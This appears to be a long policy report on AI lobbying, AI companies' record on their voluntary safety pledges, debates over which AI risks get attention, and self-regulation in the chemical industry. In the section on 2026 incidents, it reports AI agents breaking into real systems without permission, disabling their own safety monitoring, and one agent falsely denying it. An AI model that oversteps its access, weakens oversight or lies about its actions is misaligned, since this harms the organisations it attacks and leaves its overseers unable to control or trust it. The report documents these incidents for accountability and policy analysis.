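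On the capture test, there is little doubt about intent, since companies asked for preemption in writing and Leading the Future campaigns for a national framework. Policy has also shifted, at least in the executive branch, but it is less clear that the companies caused the shift. Trump and David Sacks already opposed most AI regulation, and Sacks had been a technology investor before joining the government. This may be cultural capture, or voters may simply have elected a president who agrees with part of the industry. Drafts of the order and a list of the people who commented on them would help establish whether the companies influenced it. Congress's refusals are evidence that the industry cannot get whatever it wants.

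The effect on the public depends on what replaces the state laws. A law like the FRONTIER Act might protect people better, at least at first. But if Congress blocked California's incident reports and required nothing in their place, the main gain would be lower compliance costs for companies.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before it could block a model. Evaluators would not need a licence, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require one for those who check the largest developers. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026).

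The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The proposal doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's opposition to the ten-year ban, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. But it makes Anthropic's lobbying look more like other companies' than its public statements did.

The draft shows what Anthropic wants, but it isn't yet evidence of capture because Congress hasn't adopted any of it. Anthropic's money also supports candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI's president helps to fund the other side, but OpenAI itself supports the FRONTIER Act. Anyone who claims that "the industry" captured a law therefore needs to specify which companies wanted which provision.

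### Records that would settle the question

The most useful evidence of companies' influence would be their requests to governments. Governments could publish each draft of a rule with its date, every written request for a change, and a record of which officials met which companies and what they discussed. Researchers could then see whether a company asked for a change before it was made or only welcomed it afterwards.

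Researchers would also need to count the requests that failed. Suppose a company asks for 20 changes to a bill and gets eight. If consumer groups also asked for 20 and got eight, the legislators were probably listening to everybody. If the consumer groups got only one, the company may have had special influence, or it may have made better suggestions. Someone would then have to read the changes and judge whether they served the public.

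Companies' intent is the hardest part to document. Internal messages might show whether executives wanted an exemption because they thought a rule was useless or because they expected it to work and cost them money, but such messages usually become public only through lawsuits, official investigations or leaks.

Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency rules would do enough to curb industry influence. They may be right, but the records such rules produce would still make it easier to tell influence from capture. Current records are patchy. Tran and colleagues had to file a freedom of information request to get 146 of the comments in their study, even though the comments were supposed to be public. Congress is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so if a member copied a paragraph from a company's draft into a bill, the public might never find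 out.

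## Whether AI companies have kept their promises

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2016, so there is now a decade of evidence on how well they keep them. Most of it concerns what the companies published, because outsiders have rarely been able to check anything else.

| Pledge | Main promise | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Work with other groups on best practices | Join, and watch what member companies did |
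| Google's AI principles, 2018 | Do not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Read Google's own reports |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test new models, protect them from theft, share information about risks, label AI-generated pictures and sound | Read whatever each company published |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and stop work on a model whose risks the company cannot control | See whether a framework appeared and what was in it |
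| Companies' own safety policies, from 2023 | Add safeguards as models become more dangerous | Compare successive versions of the policy |

### The Partnership on AI and Google's principles

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the founders of the Partnership on AI. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits and civic or human rights groups, according to *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). The digital rights group Access Now joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", but left in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role was shrinking, and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society groups systematically.

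One member's letter is weak evidence about a hundred organisations. Access Now also left partly over policy, because it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance and recognised that the partnership's work would never match that position. But showing that a founding company had broken its promise would have been hard for anyone, because a promise to work on best practices commits a company to very little.

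Google made a much more definite promise. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that he called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", Digital Trends reported. They included a list of uses that Google would not pursue, and Google said the list "may evolve".

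In February 2025 Google removed its promises on AI weapons and surveillance. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition and wrote that democracies should lead in AI, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful uses and requires it to help change its safety filters on request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

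Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that it withdrew after an ethics review.

Google's employees did more than anyone to bring about the 2018 pledge, but by 2026 they had less power. Around 1,000 signed a letter against the classified contract, but it had no effect. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Layoffs across the industry had also made staff easier to ignore.

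The pledge lasted nearly seven years. Google could then delete it without breaking any rule, since nobody outside the company had to agree.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. In the first version, the promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. A company could have released a new model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without testing it and still kept its promises.

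Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only documents that each company had itself published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

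The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that some people want to turn into a supervised regulator, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged 41 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for this commitment, 17 and 23 per cent, because Palantir's score is zero in their text and 100 per cent in their table.

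A company that scored zero for protecting its model weights may still have protected them. Wang and colleagues awarded a point only when they found public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish any. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Meta, for example, received credit for 20 of the 30 indicators but for none of the three on protecting weights. If it met those three without publishing evidence, its true score was 23, or 77 per cent instead of 67.

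Some scores are probably too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of the 16 signatories made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also can't show what the promises changed. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, which would help show what they did differently because of it.

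### The Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in early 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to a press release from the UK government.

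This promise was easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025. Ten of them came from the original 16 signatories. The six signatories without one were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. That would not meet the promise made in Seoul, which was to publish a framework.

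Some of the published frameworks left out the central promise. METR found that eight of the 12 included conditions for halting a model's development and nine included conditions for halting its deployment. The framework from Cohere, which had signed in Seoul, included neither.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. No company scored above 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like a pause, which makes it hard to prove later that they broke a promise.

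Stelling and colleagues accept that aviation and nuclear power set a demanding standard for such a young industry. But they also calculated that a company copying its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Most companies could therefore make much firmer promises without inventing anything new. The grades cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may behave more or less carefully than its framework suggests.

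### How companies rewrote their own policies

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to add stronger safeguards if a model became capable of certain dangerous things, such as helping people who have basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

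The policy seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them. That is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist, and no American law required them at the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their safety policies in spring 2025. In April, OpenAI gave itself the option of adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May, shortly before activating its new safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

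Anthropic made the biggest change on 24 February 2026, when it stopped describing its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It also turned protection against theft by hostile states, which the old policy would have required for more capable models, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a list of non-binding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

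Anthropic gave several reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to think it was mostly justified. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones, and they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also think the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have been so burdensome. They prefer an honest account of what the company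 will do to a promise it won't keep.

That is a fair defence of the 2026 policy, but it also means the earlier promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund concede that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Legislators who thought it was binding may have seen less need for a law.

The new reports have their own weakness, because Anthropic decides what to include and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. In November 2026 METR reviewed the company's August report and said it understated how much Anthropic's AI research was speeding up. To its credit, Anthropic had given METR access to the internal data that made this finding possible. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in making its assessment, on the ground that it could help other developers speed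 up.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Stricter or more lenient graders would have given different marks, but the finding about pause pledges depends less on the graders because anyone can compare the old and new versions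 of a published policy.

### Why principles fail to reach products

A company that intends to keep its promises still has to get its product teams to act on them. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) studied this problem in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, at a time when many technology companies had recently set up ethics teams. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics inside companies or had done so within the previous three years.

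The ethics staff had some success creating procedures, such as extra steps before a release, standard documents and reusable testing tools. They found it much harder to change the products. Product teams controlled the features and deadlines, and ethics staff had no authority to overrule them. The ethics staff relied on personal relationships and support from senior managers, and they struggled to argue for preventing harms that had not happened yet.

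Employees tended to succeed when they argued that a change would help the company comply with regulation or improve the product. For example, an employee who found that speech recognition software failed on some accents could present this as a defect. Neither argument would help an employee who thought the company shouldn't sell software that monitors workers' emotions, because the software might work perfectly and be legal. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", meaning ethics that rarely goes beyond compliance and product quality.

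Product managers might have described events differently, perhaps saying that some of the proposals were impractical. Still, the interviews suggest that a company's failure to follow its principles isn't always evidence of ethics washing, since many of these employees were trying hard to change their companies' products. They also suggest that the prospect of a law gives such employees more influence.

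Safety staff at frontier developers may have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group, and it could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' approval. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies they graded a zero for involving internal auditors.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

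In 2026 AI agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In the 2023 commitments, the companies had promised to test for risks of this kind, including hacking ability and the use of software tools.

Some of the break-ins happened during the tests themselves. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The controls failed in two ways. Someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, and the models, which had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their targets were real and carried on. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express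 (September 2026).

The companies disclosed many incidents, but often late. Anthropic published its four cases between 30 July and 9 September. Fortune reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report serious incidents to the American government within 72 hours.

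Disclosure also depended on the companies finding the incidents, and a company whose agents can switch off its monitoring may not know how many it has had. UK government testers reported a separate case involving an Anthropic model. In October 2026, OpenAI said that two of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it (ABC News, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring").

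The clearest voluntary pause came the day before the White House accord, when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model. The pause probably cost the company money, but it came months after the first break-ins, when the White House was already watching closely. It shows that a frontier developer will sometimes stop, at least once the danger is public.

### What the record supports

Supporters of self-regulation can point to real achievements. Before any American law required it, companies tested models for dangerous abilities, published the results, and gave a government institute access to some models. Anthropic built new defences to comply with its own safety policy. Companies' safety frameworks also gave legislators something to copy, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and follow it.

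Critics can point out that Google dropped its weapons pledge when AI companies were competing for defence work, and that four leading developers weakened their pause pledges when their models were approaching the thresholds. The promises that remained mostly cost less to keep or helped companies sell their products.

Both accounts fit the evidence because companies generally kept a promise while doing so was easy and revised it when it threatened their competitive position. Anthropic's weapons safeguards are a partial exception, since they took real effort, but the company itself says they came at a reasonable cost. Voluntary commitments are therefore useful for developing tests and standards, but there is little reason to rely on them for decisions that could put a company's lead at risk.

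The record can't show what companies would have done if they had promised nothing, or if a law had bound them from the start. Comparing the same conduct before and after a pledge became law would help. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes this possible because it legally requires only the largest frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so smaller developers can serve as a comparison. Suppose outside reviewers found that large developers kept 60 per cent of their framework promises before the law and 90 per cent afterwards, while smaller ones went from 60 to 65 per cent. The law would probably account for about 25 of the 30 percentage points that the large developers gained, since the smaller ones gained 5 points without that requirement.

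Researchers would also need to check whether SB 53 made companies promise less. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate. Anthropic now keeps a compliance framework for its legal duties separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It changed that policy less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and nothing published so far shows that the law played a part.

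The number of incidents that companies report would be a poor measure of success. A law that makes companies search harder will uncover more incidents, even if their models are becoming safer. The number of break-ins that victims discover would be a better measure, because it depends less on what the developer chooses to look for.

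## Whether one AI concern displaces another

The claim that work on fairness displaces work on long-run risk is causal, so showing that fairness gets more attention isn't enough to establish it.

### What would count as displacement

Suppose a government publishes 100 documents on AI policy in one year, and 60 of them deal with fairness. Two years later it publishes 200, and 80 deal with fairness. The share has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, but the number has risen by 20.

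Neither figure shows whether anything displaced fairness, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the government would have published 110 documents on fairness if nobody had mentioned long-run risk, long-run risk displaced 30 of them, even though the total rose. If it would have published 80 anyway, long-run risk displaced none. A single document can also cover both topics.

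*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version of the claim, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. It is doubtful that the talk caused the increase, because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about extinction. ChatGPT also makes most other trends in AI policy hard to interpret, since its release in November 2022 drew attention to nearly every AI topic at once.

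### Experiments on public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test so far, three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone. Everyone then rated various dangers and benefits of AI.

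The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, they corrected for the chance that some would succeed by luck. After the correction, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

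*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments tested public opinion and not how legislators spend their time. Survey respondents can give every risk the highest rating, but a committee with limited time has to choose which risks to take up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question.

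Hoes and Gilardi also tested only whether messages about extinction reduce concern about present harms. Testing the argument that privacy and fairness crowd out concern about power and long-run risk would require the reverse experiment. Still, public opinion has some influence on legislators, so if voters keep worrying about bias after reading about extinction, their representatives have a reason to keep working on bias.

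### What AI principles cover

Fairness appeared in 68 of the 84 sets of AI principles that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected, and privacy in 47. Only 14 mentioned sustainability and six mentioned solidarity. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) examined 22 major guidelines and found that privacy and fairness each appeared in 18. Only three covered whistleblower protection, two covered hidden costs such as energy use and low-paid data labelling, and two explicitly addressed democratic control of AI. In a 2019 draft of the paper, based on 21 guidelines, Hagendorff also noted that none raised the issue of industry-funded research.

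Hagendorff observed that the most popular topics were ones for which engineers had developed, or could develop, technical fixes. This supports the suspicion that ease of measurement affects what gets onto the agenda, but it doesn't show that the popular topics displaced the others.

Neither study had a category for the concentration of power or for long-run risk. Jobin and colleagues sorted everything into 11 broad principles. They would probably have counted a warning about catastrophe under avoiding harm, which appeared in 60 documents. A demand to share AI's benefits widely would probably have gone under fairness. Their figures therefore don't show how many guidelines ignored either concern.

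Hagendorff also says that the guidelines don't discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, but at least two of the 22 do. OpenAI's 2018 charter is mainly about artificial general intelligence, and in it the company promises to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, have a section on longer-term issues. They call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to the expected impact, and for strict control of AI systems that improve themselves.

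The Asilomar Principles also cover personal privacy and the sharing of AI's economic benefits, and California's legislature endorsed all 23 of them in 2018. The fact that one short document covers both sets of concerns is weak evidence against displacement, because adding a 24th principle takes almost no effort. Limits on money and time matter much more when a government has to pay inspectors or schedule a vote.

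### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recently, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI, including bills, laws and executive orders, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model had classified which risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures against them.

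| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Concentrated power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 (3%) | 1 |

Fairness does not dominate this list. Eighty-four documents mention AI that works less well for some groups, but many of these may also mention discrimination. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, get about as much attention as fairness. The listed risk closest to losing control of AI gets much less attention.

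Concentrated power is the most neglected of the five, although experts rank it highly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three AI risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Concentrated power came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent of them, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

That is good evidence of neglect, but the neglect has several possible causes. The collection mostly leaves out general laws, so it would miss a competition law that limits AI companies without mentioning AI, as well as general laws against discrimination. Hung and colleagues suggest that questions about who gets the benefits of AI are hard to agree on and affect too many people to assess easily. Legislators might have avoided these questions even if nobody had mentioned bias.

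The count is also a snapshot, so it can't show whether mentions of one risk fell as mentions of another rose. It gives a bill that died in committee the same weight as a major executive order. The MIT researchers who ran the classification project warn that the language model tended to label documents as covering risks that they did not cover.

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, policies and other governance instruments against 29 kinds of risk. A zero meant that an instrument ignored the risk, and a three meant that it contained both rules and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. Most concerns have hardly any rules, so it is hard to believe that rules for one concern are displacing rules for the others.

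Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the papers from leading AI conferences and found about 600 on AI safety in 2022 (9 per cent of all papers) and more than 2,000 in 2025 (12 per cent). Discrimination and hate speech remained one of the two main safety topics throughout. In the technical documents of leading AI developers, cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years of the period, while discrimination remained as high a priority as it had been at the start.

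This looks much more like growth than displacement, but some subjects stayed neglected while the field tripled in size. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, ten concerned effects on people's thinking and mental health. In the whole search, two papers dealt with addiction to AI and none with the loss of skills.

### What American lawmakers took up

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024. Three were about regulating AI in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Although privacy was part of its remit, the subcommittee took evidence at the second hearing from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who were all known for warning about long-run risk. Bengio and Russell, both computer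 scientists, had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Leach identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values. When the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, discussed a pause, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that such beliefs drew attention away from present harms. They also drew attention away from a pause, which many people wanted because of long-run risk. If Leach is right, optimism about AI narrowed the discussion at the expense of both those concerned about present harms and those concerned about long-run risk. However, Leach selected quotations and did not count how much time each topic received, and the same 15 hours of testimony could also have supplied plenty of quotations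 showing senators' worries.

Senator Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI in the autumn of 2023. One covered privacy and liability, and another covered risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios", but none was specifically about competition or the power of large companies.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also addressed both concerns. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and told agencies to act against AI discrimination in areas such as housing. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The change of party in the White House affected both causes more than any competition between them did.

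State legislatures have passed laws on both AI discrimination and frontier models. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 against AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and California and New York later passed laws on frontier models. Governor Newsom signed California's frontier model law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and the state's new civil rights regulations on automated hiring took effect two days later. The legislature wrote the law and a civil rights agency wrote the regulations, so work on one took little time from work on the other.

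Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that the bill was too broad, and there is no sign that signing SB 53 had made him less willing to sign another AI bill, as someone who believes in displacement might argue.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain offers a clearer case of an institution choosing between concerns. In 2024 a House of Lords committee said that fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate risks, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts. A year later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech.

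Within that institute, security displaced fairness, the opposite of what critics of the focus on fairness would predict. The effect on the British government as a whole is less certain, because its data protection and equality regulators can still investigate biased software.

The history of the EU's AI Act fits the view that the policy agenda grows better than the view that one concern displaces another. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. It concentrated on particular uses of AI and required developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to examine their training data for bias. National governments began adding general-purpose systems to the draft in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023,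 and the final Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, though companies lobbied over how strict it should be.

The fairness duties grew in the same period. The final Act kept the 2021 proposal's requirement to check training data for bias. It also added a requirement that public bodies, and some companies such as banks and insurers, assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

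After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties on frontier risk to a bill originally designed around product safety and fundamental rights. Without that bill, they would have had to start from nothing and might have taken years longer. In this case, work on fairness probably helped put long-run risk on the agenda.

The order in which the duties apply is less favourable to fairness. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply since August 2025, whereas the duties for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest. The code of practice for general-purpose models also made the assessment of large-scale discrimination optional while it was still in draft. An advocate of fairness could reasonably say that frontier risk became a concern later but was addressed first. However, the postponement of the high-risk duties had other causes, including unfinished technical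 standards and pressure to reduce the burden on European companies.

### Privacy law and market concentration

A privacy rule can increase large companies' power even if every legislator pays close attention to that power. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that concentration among website suppliers had risen 17 per cent a week after enforcement began, and they traced much of the rise to suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the results. If three suppliers have 50, 30 and 20 customers, the total is 0.38. If 10 of the smallest supplier's customers then leave and don't switch to another, the total rises by 14 per cent to 0.43, although the largest supplier has gained no customers.

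The 17 per cent figure describes a single week, and the overall rise did not last. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers that websites used and market concentration had both returned to roughly their earlier levels, although the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinised most.

To study whether the law kept new companies out, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel looked at 4.1 million apps in Google's app store for "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022). They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gains from better privacy.

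Investment in young companies also fell. In a 2018 working paper, "The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment", Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European technology ventures with American ones. After the law took effect, European ventures closed 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week than expected from the comparison, and raised 39.6 per cent less in the average deal. These figures cover only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

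These effects did not depend on anyone being distracted. The GDPR temporarily added to Google's power after it took effect in May 2018, even though European officials were paying a great deal of attention to that power. In July 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for using its Android phone software to protect its search engine from competition.

The difference matters because the two problems have different remedies. Legislators who have neglected market power to work on privacy can hold a hearing on market power. A hearing won't help small companies that can't afford to comply with a privacy rule, but an exemption or a simpler rule might. A costly safety rule could cause the same problem for small companies, so the GDPR studies are no reason to prefer rules on long-run risk to rules on privacy.

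### A study that could settle the question

Counting topics alone can't show whether one AI concern displaces another, because it leaves out what would have happened otherwise. A better study would vary the attention one concern receives, preferably at random, and measure how attention to the others changes.

Such an experiment is feasible. For "Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting" (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. They found that stories engaged legislators' offices about as well as expert information did. Researchers could use the same method to send half the offices a series of briefings on biased hiring software, then follow all the offices for two years.

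Suppose the briefed offices sponsored 50 more bills on fairness than the others, 10 fewer on concentrated power or long-run risk, and 40 fewer on subjects unrelated to AI. Displacement would be real but small, since only 10 of the 50 extra fairness bills would have replaced bills on another AI concern. If all 50 had replaced bills on concentrated power or long-run risk, the critics would be right. To test whether concern about long-run risk also displaces fairness, researchers would need to send briefings on long-run risk to a third group of offices.

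Emails may be too weak to change what an office does over two years, but real events have a stronger effect. After AI agents broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, many legislators had a new reason to work on loss of control. Researchers could compare committees' plans from that spring with what the committees did in the autumn to see whether they cancelled work on fairness, other AI subjects or something else. They could do the same after the next scandal over a biased system. Staff calendars would be more useful than published documents, since a cancelled hearing leaves no transcript.

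Researchers need to test for false reassurance separately. They could give legislative staff a description of a company that screens job applicants for most of a country's large employers, and tell half of them that its software had passed a fairness audit. All of them would then list what they wanted to ask the company. If those told about the audit asked fewer questions about the company's hold over the job market, fairness checks would be narrowing the agenda in the way the critics describe.

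## Self-regulation and conduct in other industries

AI companies' safety promises go back only ten years. Chemical makers, nuclear plants, stockbrokers, accountants and power companies have policed themselves for much longer. Researchers have measured conduct in some of these industries and found that it improved in some cases but not in others. The differences suggest when self-regulation works, although none of these industries is much like AI.

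### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies also suffered when others made mistakes. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to join.

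Responsible Care had six codes listing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but not to reach any particular level. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grade. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

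King and Lenox tested the programme with a federal database to which American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

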